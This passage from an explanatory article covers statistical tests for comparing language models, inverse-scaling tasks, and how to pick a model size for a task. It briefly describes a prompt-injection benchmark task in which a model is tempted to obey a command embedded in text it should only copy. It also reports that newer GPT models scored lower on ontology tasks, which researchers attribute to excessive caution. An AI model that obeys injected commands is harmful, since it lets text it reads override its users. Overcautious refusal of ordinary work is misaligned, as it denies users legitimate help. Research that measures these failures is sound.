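### Counting the items on which two models disagree

When two models answer the same items, a better test is available. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to rank them. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore uses only the items on which exactly one model is right. Let b be the number that only the smaller model gets right and c the number that only the larger one does. Then

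z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose the smaller model answers 274 of 500 items correctly and the larger one 250, with the answers divided as follows.

| | Larger model right | Larger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | 212 | 62 |
| Smaller model wrong | 38 | 188 |

The models disagree on 100 items, split 62 to 38, so z is (62 − 38) / √100 = 2.4. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. The unpaired test gives a z of only 1.5 for the same scores because it treats the two models' answers as unrelated, in which case they would disagree on about 250 items.

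In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a version of McNemar's test to check whether methods that make a model more efficient also make it less accurate. One such method lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points on 25,282 items. The original and altered models disagreed on only 9 percent of items, so even this small drop was highly significant (p ≈ 0.00002). They tested only for a drop in accuracy because they wanted to detect harm. A comparison of two model sizes, where either could be more accurate, should test for a difference in both directions.

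Even the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on another. When Kübler and colleagues reran a model with the same settings, 1.3 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On different hardware or software, up to 2.8 percent changed. They attribute this to small rounding errors, which accumulate and can change a word in the output.

Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare models with random guessing, but not with one another. Their published accuracies don't show how often two models disagreed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for estimating this, based on comparisons of many pairs of models. On most tests, two models with similar accuracy p disagree on about p(1 − p) of the items, which is 25 percent at an accuracy of 50 percent and 9 percent at 90 percent.

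By this rule, the Llama models would disagree on about 21 percent of the simple items, and z would rise from 1.7 to 2.4. The rule may not hold for models whose answers were mostly invalid, but the smaller Llama model's lead would be significant at any rate of disagreement below about 31 percent. A paired test might therefore show that the lead was unlikely to be due to chance.

The other two results are clearer. Flan-T5-XL leads Flan-UL2 by 23 items in 2,000, which would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than 7 percent of the items. The rule gives an estimate of about 23 percent, so the lead is probably not significant. Flan-T5-XXL leads by 286 items, which gives a z of at least 8 however often the models disagreed.

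### How many items a comparison needs

A researcher can work out in advance how many items a paired test needs. Let g be the true gap and d the share of items on which the models disagree, both as fractions. For an 80 percent chance of finding the gap significant at the 5 percent level, Miller's formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

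| True gap | Items if models disagree on 10% | On 20% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 1,248 |
| 3 points | 864 | 1,736 | 3,480 |
| 2 points | 1,954 | 3,917 | 7,841 |
| 1 point | 7,841 | 15,690 | 31,388 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many items. Each argument dataset has 500 items. If the models disagree on 20 percent of them, the gap has to be about 5.6 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

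When a test has too few items, significant results are also more likely to exaggerate the true gap or get its direction wrong, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Suppose the larger model is really 2 points better and the models disagree on 20 percent of 500 items. The standard error is 2 points, so a measured gap must exceed 3.9 points to be significant. Any significant result favoring the larger model will therefore show nearly twice the true gap or more. If the larger model is only half a point better, about one significant result in four will favor the smaller model.

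### Searching many tasks for a reversal

The 5 percent threshold applies to a single comparison chosen in advance. Suppose two equally good models take 11 independent tests. On each one, the smaller model has a 2.5 percent chance of a significant lead by luck. The chance that it gets at least one is

1 − 0.975¹¹ = 24 percent.

For the 57 subjects of MMLU, the same calculation gives 76 percent. If the larger model is really better, the smaller one will win by luck less often, but trying several prompts and scoring methods makes a lucky win more likely.

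The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The five open models in the argument study form ten pairs, which makes 110 zero-shot comparisons across 11 datasets. The threshold therefore falls from 5 percent to about 0.05 percent, which requires a z of about 3.5. The Llama gap on IBM Evidence easily meets this threshold. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, applies the divided threshold to the first, and relaxes the threshold slightly for each later result until one fails.

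Benjamini and Hochberg's method is even less strict, because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any false findings at all. The library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every pair of models, including pairs a researcher might have left out of the report. A correction that counts only the published comparisons is too lenient.

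Kübler and colleagues offer a test for cases where a difference may affect only one task. It compares the strongest result on any task with simulations of how strong that result would be if the models were equally good. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the overall drop was only 0.11 points and could easily have been chance, but a result as strong as the largest drop on a single task would occur only 1.4 percent of the time if the models were equally good. But they tried ten variants of this model, and the chance of at least one result that strong among ten is about 13 percent.

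The best check is to write down the reversal as a prediction and test it on new items from the same source. This is especially important when researchers look for reversals on single questions, as Hakim did in a study of items on which small models won.

### Comparing sizes one item at a time

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, found a way to estimate how often larger models really are worse on particular items. They used BERT, an older kind of language model that researchers usually fine-tune, or train further, for each task. They pretrained ten models at each of five sizes, from MINI with 4 layers to LARGE with 24. Each of the ten had a different random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, making 50 models per size.

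The main test was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With only one model of each size, LARGE did worse than BASE, the next size down, on 4.5 percent of items and better on 7 percent. But two BASE models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers on about 8 percent of items, although their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Chance differences in training could therefore explain most of the apparent reversals.

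Zhong and colleagues instead measured how often models of each size got each item right, and compared the sizes in four steps:

1. For each item, subtract the small models' success rate from the large models' rate.
2. Count the items on which the rate falls by at least a chosen amount, such as 40 points.
3. Regroup the models so that each of two groups contains half of the small models and half of the large ones, and repeat the count. The groups differ only by luck, so this count estimates the false discoveries.
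4. Subtract the second count from the first.

For MINI and LARGE, the first count was 4.22 percent of the items and the second was 0.35 percent. The difference between them implies that LARGE was worse on at least about 4 percent of the items, though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Zhong and colleagues proved that, if the training runs are independent, the true share is on average at least as large as this difference. Five models fine-tuned from one pretrained model are not independent, so the researchers combined each set of five into one before counting. Treating all 50 models as independent would have given 6 percent.

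The gap between BASE and LARGE was smaller, and the minimum share of items on which LARGE was worse was also smaller, at 1.2 percent. A standard method, testing each item separately and then applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, found no such items for this pair, even with ten pretrained models of each size.

These results show that a larger model can do worse than a smaller one on some questions, even when the design and training data stay the same. They don't show how often this happens in current models, which are far larger than BERT and mostly answer without fine-tuning for a particular test. Repeating the study on them would require pretraining each size more than once. Two pretrained models per size were enough to find some real reversals between every pair of BERT sizes, but even two runs are expensive for large models.

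### Variation between training runs

Developers usually release a model from only one training run at each size. A paired test can therefore show that the released Llama-2-7B beats the released Llama-2-13B on a kind of item, but not that 7-billion-parameter models trained this way generally beat 13-billion-parameter ones, because another run of either size might have scored differently.

How much results vary between seeds depends on the training and the test. The overall MNLI accuracy of the BERT models had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points across seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports much larger variation from fine-tuning the same model repeatedly with different seeds and testing it on 1,000 items. The error from the choice of items was plus or minus 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

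A model's score also depends on when training stops. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, report that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions from one training run. They also trained 20 models of this size, changing the starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also showed more variation between the last saved versions of a single run. A developer can therefore use the saved versions from one run to judge which benchmarks are noisy, without extra training runs.

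Variation between seeds or saved versions cannot replace the standard error. All the runs use the same questions, so, as Wang points out, comparing them cannot show how the result would change with different questions. A claim about model sizes in general needs several training runs and enough questions.

A model can also give different answers to the same question when it chooses its words partly at random, as most do in ordinary use. Wang found that this randomness usually adds more uncertainty to a comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging several answers per question reduces that uncertainty. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. A paired test with averaging needs a gap of only 2 to 4 points.

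If a second model judges the answers, its judgments add uncertainty too. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined judgments of safety and political ideology. Standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. Adding more items doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the reported error but not the judge's bias.

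### Wrong labels on easy tests

Random mistakes in the answer key cannot by themselves make a worse model score higher on average than a better one. If a share w < 1/2 of the labels on a two-label test is wrong at random, the expected gap between two models shrinks to 1 − 2w times its true size, but their order stays the same. Wrong labels can reverse the order on average only if the smaller model is more likely than the larger one to match them.

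This can happen when the answer key gives a tempting wrong answer. Vendrow and colleagues found an example in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. The question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and 28 cookies in total, then asks how many bags there are. The answer key lists 2, so a model gets the point if it divides 28 by 14 without reading carefully, but not if it correctly answers 14.

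Suppose 12 of 300 questions have wrong labels of this kind. The larger model answers all 12 correctly but is marked wrong on them. It also makes 3 mistakes on the other questions, so it loses 15 points and scores 95 percent. The smaller model makes 8 mistakes on the other questions but gives the same wrong answer as the label on 8 of the 12, so it loses only 12 points and scores 96 percent. On a hard test where the models make 100 and 150 real mistakes, the same 12 labels would hardly matter.

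Vendrow and colleagues measured how much of the apparent error on older benchmarks came from faulty questions and labels. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected each question that any model got wrong. In SVAMP, they removed 27 of 300 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to three more. The table shows the average number of errors per model before and after cleaning, on two samples of school mathematics problems.

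| Benchmark | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |

Faulty items caused most of the apparent model errors on the original SVAMP questions, but only 5 percent of the errors on the high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. The cleaning may have missed some faults, because nobody would have inspected a question on which every model's answer matched a wrong label.

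The few reversals left after cleaning are tiny. On GSM8K, the November version of GPT-4o made seven errors and GPT-4o mini made six. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the 70-billion-parameter version on only one benchmark, also by a single item. A one-item difference is no evidence of a reversal. The 405B model's overall lead of 50 items, by contrast, has a z-score of at least 3.9, even if the two Llama models never missed the same question.

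Wrong labels don't explain every reversal. Zhong and colleagues took items that MINI models almost always got right and LARGE models almost always got wrong, mixed them with ordinary items, and checked the labels by hand without knowing which items were which. On MNLI, they judged 9 percent of the labels on the reversed items wrong and another 17 percent debatable, compared with 5 percent each on the ordinary items. But they judged 66 percent of the labels on the reversed items clearly correct, and they found no pattern in those items that would explain why the larger models failed.

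A few wrong labels are enough to create a small reversal. On a two-label test, correcting the label of an item that only the smaller model got right takes one correct answer from that model and adds one to the larger model's total. A lead of 2 percentage points on 500 items is 10 items, so five such corrections would erase it. Anyone checking the labels should review all the items on which the models disagree, without seeing which model gave which answer. Checking only the larger model's apparent mistakes would find the label errors that lowered its score but miss those that raised it.

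## Tasks on which larger models really do worse

Larger models still do worse on some tasks even when the test conditions match, there are many items and the labels are correct. The best-known examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022 that offered money for tasks on which scores fall steadily as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the contest was run and what the entrants found.

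### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Each entrant submitted at least 300 items, an argument that the task mattered and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored. Because entrants could try items on GPT-3 first, they might have kept only those that its larger versions happened to get wrong. The organizers therefore also ran the tasks on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not use. Paid annotators answered at least 50 items from each winning task and agreed with the answer keys 98 to 100 percent of the time. Without this check, entrants could easily have won by swapping the labels on a true-or-false test, which would almost certainly produce inverse scaling.

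Reviewers rated each entry on how clear the trend was, how much harm the failure could do, what it revealed about models, how novel it was, how surprising it was, and how well the items covered the task. The organizers awarded third prizes of $5,000 to eleven of the 99 entries. They awarded no second or grand prizes, largely because no entry made a compelling case that the failure had serious practical consequences.

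The table lists the winners with the cause that McKenzie and colleagues propose for each.

| Task | Proposed cause | What the model must do | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | memorized text | repeat a sentence exactly, with its typo | correct the typo |
| Memo Trap | memorized text | end a famous phrase with a different word | give the usual ending |
| Redefine | memorized text | use a new meaning for a word or symbol | use the usual meaning |
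| Prompt Injection | memorized text | copy or capitalize a sentence that contains a command | obey the command |
| Modus Tollens | flawed training text | accept that "if P then Q" and "not Q" imply "not P" | reject the inference |
| Pattern Match Suppression | easier task | break a repeating pattern at the end | continue the pattern |
| NeQA | easier task | answer a question containing "not" | overlook the "not" |
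| Sig Figs | easier task | round to a number of significant figures | round to that many decimal places |
| Into the Unknown | easier task | choose new information that would help answer a question | choose information already given |
| Hindsight Neglect | misleading examples | judge a bet by its odds | judge it by its outcome |
| Repetitive Algebra | misleading examples | solve a simple equation | copy the last example's answer |

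The organizers scored ten of the tasks by the probability the model gave each answer option, so no answer could be invalid. They scored Prompt Injection by the model's loss on the correct output. McKenzie and colleagues ordered the models by training compute, not parameter count. But in the GPT-3 and Anthropic series, every size was trained on the same number of tokens, so differences in the amount of training text cannot explain a fall in performance within either series.

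### Memorized phrases

Memo Trap has 936 items. In one, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The options are "heavy." and "fonder.", and the first is correct. To answer correctly, the model must follow the instruction rather than complete the proverb as it learned it in pretraining. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining. They cite earlier work in which each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of training text memorized by roughly 19 percentage points.

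Scores fell steadily as models grew in most series. The two exceptions were OPT and Google's PaLM, whose scores still dropped from above chance to below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than any GPT-3 model.

A model that ignored the instruction and had never seen the proverb would score about 50 percent, so the smallest models' higher scores do not show that they follow the instruction better. The PaLM model with 1 billion parameters scored 54.6 percent and the one with 62 billion scored 31.0 percent. That gap is more than ten standard errors, so the reversal is real, but neither model was reliable enough to use for this task.

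### Negated questions

NeQA consists of 300 multiple-choice questions from an existing test, with "not" added after the word "is", which changes the right answer. One question is what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". Small models scored close to chance, but many model series fell below chance above about 10²² operations of training compute.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to an easier task contained in the real one. Saying what a beagle is takes less skill than saying what it isn't, and a model that can do only the easier task will pick "dog" even when the question is negated.

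A toy model with two possible answers makes the argument exact. Let a be the chance that a language model knows the answer to the plain question, and n the chance that it applies the negation. It can be right in two ways. It may know the plain answer and apply the negation, with probability na. Or it may get the plain question wrong and also miss the negation, so that the two mistakes cancel, with probability (1 − n)(1 − a). Therefore

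accuracy = na + (1 − n)(1 − a).

| Language model | a | n | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

The medium model knows far more than the small one and scores 40 points lower. The same formula can be written as

accuracy = 0.5 + 2(a − 0.5)(n − 0.5),

which shows when knowledge helps. If the model applies the negation less than half the time, every increase in a lowers its accuracy. If it applies the negation more than half the time, every increase in a raises it. At exactly half, accuracy stays at 50 percent however much the model knows.

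The formula assumes that the two kinds of mistake are independent, which may not be true of real questions. A researcher can still use it to test why a model fails, by asking the same questions without "not" to measure a and then solving for n. If a rises with size while n stays low, the larger model has the knowledge but fails at negation.

### Flawed training text and misleading examples

Among the winning tasks, McKenzie and colleagues attribute only the Modus Tollens result to imitation of flawed text. People often get this form of inference wrong, so the training data may contain many examples of the error. McKenzie and colleagues group this result with an older finding that larger models gave fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

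The evidence from the Modus Tollens task is weak because the correct answer to every item is "Yes". A model would score 100 percent by always answering "Yes" and zero by always answering "No", without any reasoning in either case. Most scores were close to one of these extremes. A general shift toward answering "No" would lower the score in the same way as a learned fallacy.

In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The labels are correct, but they fit two rules, judging a bet by its odds and judging it by its result. The final question describes a bad bet that won. Small models answer almost at random, while larger ones consistently apply the wrong rule and judge the bet by its result.

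The four causes are interpretations of the tasks, and they overlap. The organizers' announcement of the second-round winners, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, gives Redefine as an example of a hidden easier task, while the later paper classifies it under memorized text. Both descriptions fit, because using a symbol's usual meaning is easier and also repeats a pattern from the training text.

### Trends that turn upward

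If larger models eventually learn the harder task, scores should fall and then recover as models grow, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Wei, Kim and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) by running all eleven tasks on PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives loss, so lower is better.

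| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
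| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | rising |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | inverse |

Six tasks became U-shaped, one rose throughout and four stayed inverse. These labels simplify the results. Of the four inverse tasks, only Redefine gets worse with every increase in model size. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the 540-billion-parameter model still scores below the 1-billion-parameter one, despite the upturn.

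The 1-billion-parameter model is a poor baseline, however, because it was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. Among the three models trained on the same amount of text, the largest clearly beats the 8-billion-parameter model on six tasks and is about level with it on Pattern Match Suppression and Prompt Injection. It does worse on three tasks. The 6-point drop on NeQA could be chance, since that task has only 300 items, but the largest model also scores 21 points lower on Redefine and 13 points lower on Into the Unknown.

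Wei and colleagues removed much of the remaining inverse scaling by putting one solved example before each question. Performance on Redefine became flat across model sizes, and performance on the other three inverse tasks became U-shaped. The result for Pattern Match Suppression depended on the example used. When every question came with the same example, the larger models' scores stayed near zero.

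Adding step-by-step reasoning to the solved example raised the score of the largest model, PaLM 540B, to 83.4 percent on Into the Unknown and 89.0 percent on NeQA. If the model could answer 95 percent of the plain NeQA questions, then by the negation formula its original score of 40.0 percent means it applied the negation about 39 percent of the time. It would have done so about 63 percent of the time with the solved example alone and 93 percent with reasoning added. On Sig Figs, however, reasoning lowered the model's score from 72.8 to 32.5 percent.

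### The same tasks on later models

GPT-4 solved several of the tasks in 2023. McKenzie and colleagues report that it had near-perfect scores on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and good scores on Into the Unknown and Hindsight Neglect, but failed on Memo Trap.

The best models now do well on Redefine, the task on which the problem was most persistent in PaLM. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three current models on the task's 1,244 items. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent. When the redefinition was missing, both chose the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time, so they had not simply lost the old association.

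DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 63.0 percent, where chance is 50 percent. The smallest PaLM model scored 71.5 percent, though the two tests may have used different methods to read the answers. The weakness may also be particular to these items, some of which are odd. For example, one requires the first digit of "998+109" when the sum is to be read as text. On Wu and Xiao's own questions about invented company vocabularies, the slightly older DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 97 percent once it had the definition. The results cover only three models from two developers and give no sizes, so they don't establish whether a larger DeepSeek model would do better or worse.

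Wu and Xiao did not test the other ten tasks. GPT-4's poor result on Memo Trap is more than three years old, so it is weak evidence of how models perform in late 2026.

### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning usually helps. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which longer reasoning makes performance worse. This differs from the reversals above because the model stays the same and only the length of its reasoning changes.

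The simplest task mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always 2. One to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code, come between the description and the question. With the mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer.

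Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked the model for a shorter or longer chain of reasoning, and they also collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The second method gave the largest drop, from 70 to 30 percent for DeepSeek R1 with five distractions, but it is weaker evidence about cause because a model may write more when it is already confused. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the length themselves. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods, so longer reasoning probably caused some of its decline.

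The effect also varied between tasks and models. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were code and the researchers set the length. When predicting students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 put less weight on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning lengthened. Giving it a few examples of real students largely corrected this. Accuracy can also fall with longer reasoning in audio models. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a training method that removes this fall by rewarding good reasoning steps.

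Gema and colleagues also tested models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and found that longer reasoning rarely lowered scores. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily hurt performance on tasks where larger models do worse. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

### Reversals on ordinary tests

Entrants designed the prize tasks to make larger models fail, so those tasks cannot show how often larger models do worse elsewhere. The most systematic evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 of them from four families on eight standard benchmarks, with 29,386 questions per model. It compared every pair of sizes within a family on each category of question, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles, and counted the questions that only one of the two models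 got right. It defined a reversal as a case where the smaller model got at least five more of these questions right than the larger one.

The larger model did worse than the smaller one in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. Only 133 of these differences, 1.3 percent of all comparisons, were statistically significant before correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance alone could produce that many if enough of the pairs were nearly equal in skill.

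In the strongest cases, the smaller model's lead is too large to be luck. On a set of 71 basic economics questions, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was right and the 27-billion version wrong on 31, and the reverse happened on three. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this favorable to the smaller one would occur about 4 times in 10 million, which is still convincing after allowing for all 10,434 comparisons. Mislabeled questions don't explain a result like this either. People checked a sample of questions from across the study that the smaller model got right and the larger one got wrong, and they judged only about 16 percent of them ambiguous or wrongly labeled.

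Some of the other large reversals depend on how size is measured. In the reversal with the widest margin in number of questions, a dense Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters beat a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which only 3 billion are active. The winner was therefore the larger model by active parameters. When Saxena and colleagues kept only pairs in which one model had at least twice as many active parameters as the other, reversals remained in 2.9 percent of comparisons.

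Reversals became rarer as the size gap grew. They occurred in about 6 percent of comparisons between neighboring sizes, but in only 9 of 666 (1.4 percent) between the smallest and largest models of the three families with more than two sizes. None of the nine involved InternVL3.5, whose models range from 1 to 241 billion parameters. A reversal between neighbors may therefore have more to do with something specific to one model than with larger models being worse at the task. Models in the same family can differ in their training data and in the component that processes images, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of parameter count.

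The prompt also mattered here. Saxena and colleagues had told the models to answer with only a letter or a short phrase. When they retested the 375 cases with step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model kept a lead of five or more questions in 96 of them. Part of the change came from the smaller models, which got worse in 251 cases.

Comparable figures for text-only models are less reliable. Hakim found that small models did better than larger ones on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of individual questions, depending on the benchmark, but long answers and unreadable formats may account for many of these cases. Together with the vision-language results, this suggests that lasting reversals affect at most a few percent of question categories when two models are close in size, and fewer when they are far apart.

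A lack of improvement with size is a separate problem from larger models doing worse. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) reports on 112 models that had to judge whether a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. Parameter count explained only 2 percent of the variation in their scores. Larger models did somewhat better on control questions where the quantity really did change, apparently because they were more biased towards answering that it had changed.

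## Choosing a model size for a task

Lasting reversals are uncommon, so between two sizes of the same model the larger one is usually the safer guess. But people rarely get to choose between two models that differ only in size. Their candidates come from different families and years, and a smaller model may do the job well enough at a fraction of the price. The most reliable way to decide is to test a few candidates on the task itself:

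1. Collect real examples of the task and write down the right answers.
2. Sort them into easy and hard items before any candidate has answered them.
3. Shortlist models across a wide range of sizes and release dates.
4. Run every candidate under the same conditions.
5. Measure accuracy on each group of items, and the cost and time per item.
6. Estimate what an error costs, and pick the model or combination of models with the lowest total.

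### Testing on the real task

Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) built such a test for the UK Health Security Agency in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*. They assembled 16 tasks that resemble the agency's work and ran 11 open-weight models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, on each one. They wrote the prompts using a fifth of the items and kept the rest for scoring, so no prompt could be fitted to the scored items.

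The models are old, but the results show why the real task matters. The table gives scores in percent for two sizes of Llama 3.1, tested with no examples in the prompt. The scores are accuracy, except for food extraction, which uses F1.

| Task | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding recommendations in official guidance | 86 | 86 |
| Extracting foods from restaurant reviews | 88 | 88 |
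| Working out a country from a place of birth | 89 | 93 |
| Spotting possible stomach illness in a review | 84 | 94 |
| Classifying causal claims in research papers | 39 | 53 |
| Classifying contacts in an outbreak by a written protocol | 26 | 49 |

An organization that only needs to extract foods gains nothing from the larger model. The larger model is far better at classifying contacts, but it is still wrong about half the time, so neither model may be usable as it stands. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised most models' scores on that task by more than 10 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was one of the two exceptions.

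Hard items are often a small part of the real workload, so a random sample may contain too few of them to compare models. It helps to collect extra hard items, then weight the easy and hard groups by their real shares when calculating the overall score. A test of a few hundred items can only detect gaps of several points or more. If two models are closer than that, the cheaper one is the sensible choice unless errors would have very serious consequences.

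### Shortlisting across sizes and release dates

A shortlist of models with similar sizes can miss the point at which a model becomes useful. Babaei Giglou and colleagues found such a point in their August 2026 study of ontology learning. They tested 13 models from the Qwen and GPT series on three tasks:

- In term typing, the model assigns a term to its class.
- In taxonomy discovery, it works out which classes belong under which.
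- In relation extraction, it identifies other relations between classes.

The data came from four existing ontologies, two in materials science and two in medicine. For each item, a search program retrieved the ten most similar entries from the ontology and added them to the prompt. All 13 models ran with the same entries, prompts, and settings, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over the ontologies that had data for each task: three for term typing, four for taxonomy discovery and three for relation extraction. For mixture-of-experts models, it lists total and active parameters.

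| Model | Term typing | Taxonomy discovery | Relation extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 27.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 27.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 45.2 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B (3B active) | 35.9 | 15.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (10B active) | 36.1 | 19.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 36.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B (3B active) | 28.9 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
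| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 32.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.3 | 31.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.1 | 30.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 29.1 | 10.2 |

Among the dense Qwen3.5 models, scores hardly changed between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The largest gains on term typing and taxonomy discovery came between 9 and 27 billion, where the term-typing score on MatWerk, a materials ontology, rose from 36.1 to 58.1.

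The smallest models failed because they accepted too many candidates. On term typing for MatWerk, the 0.8-billion-parameter model had 100 percent recall and 14 percent precision, while the 27-billion-parameter model had 86 percent recall and 44 percent precision. The 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models had identical precision and recall on all three term-typing datasets, which would happen if both accepted every class offered. Someone who compared only these two models would have concluded that size makes no difference, even though neither was really doing the task.

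The dense 27-billion-parameter model led the 122-billion mixture-of-experts model on term typing, but this lead is uncertain because the three datasets contain only 19, 29 and 53 terms. Its 5.5-point lead on the smallest dataset could depend on one or two terms. The 122-billion model led on all four taxonomy datasets, which are much larger, though the dense model was ahead on average at relation extraction.

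Newer releases were sometimes worse. Qwen3.6 27B scored lower than Qwen3.5 27B on term typing but higher on taxonomy discovery. GPT-5.5 averaged higher on term typing than any of its three GPT-5.6 successors, and GPT-5.6 Luna found the right class for only one of the 19 terms in the smallest dataset. Babaei Giglou and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution in the newer GPT models. A shortlist should include the previous release of a promising model, especially if it already works well on the task.

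None of the candidate models was good enough at relation extraction in the other materials ontology. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.2 percent, the largest scored 1.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 4.1 percent. When even the strongest candidate fails, changing the task or keeping a person in charge will help more than choosing another model size.

### Where smaller models win

A good recent model often beats an average larger one. *Medmarks*, by Warner and colleagues, shows this for the Qwen3 Thinking models, which reason before they answer. The table compares three of them with the average model in their own size group and in the next larger group. Win rate summarizes how a model does against the other models across the medical benchmarks.

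| Qwen3 Thinking model | Win rate | Average of its size group | Average of the next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.483 | 0.373 | 0.455 |
| 14B | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.502 |
| 30B (3B active) | 0.564 | 0.502 | 0.546 |

The 14-billion-parameter model almost matched the average of the group two sizes up. Hermes 4 70B had the same win rate as Qwen3 4B Thinking, which has about one seventeenth as many parameters.

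These comparisons are between a strong small model and average larger ones, many of which don't reason before answering. Within the Qwen3 Thinking series, the win rate kept rising with size, to about 0.60 for the model with 235 billion parameters. The results are a good reason to test a strong small model before paying for a large one, but they don't show that extra parameters don't help.

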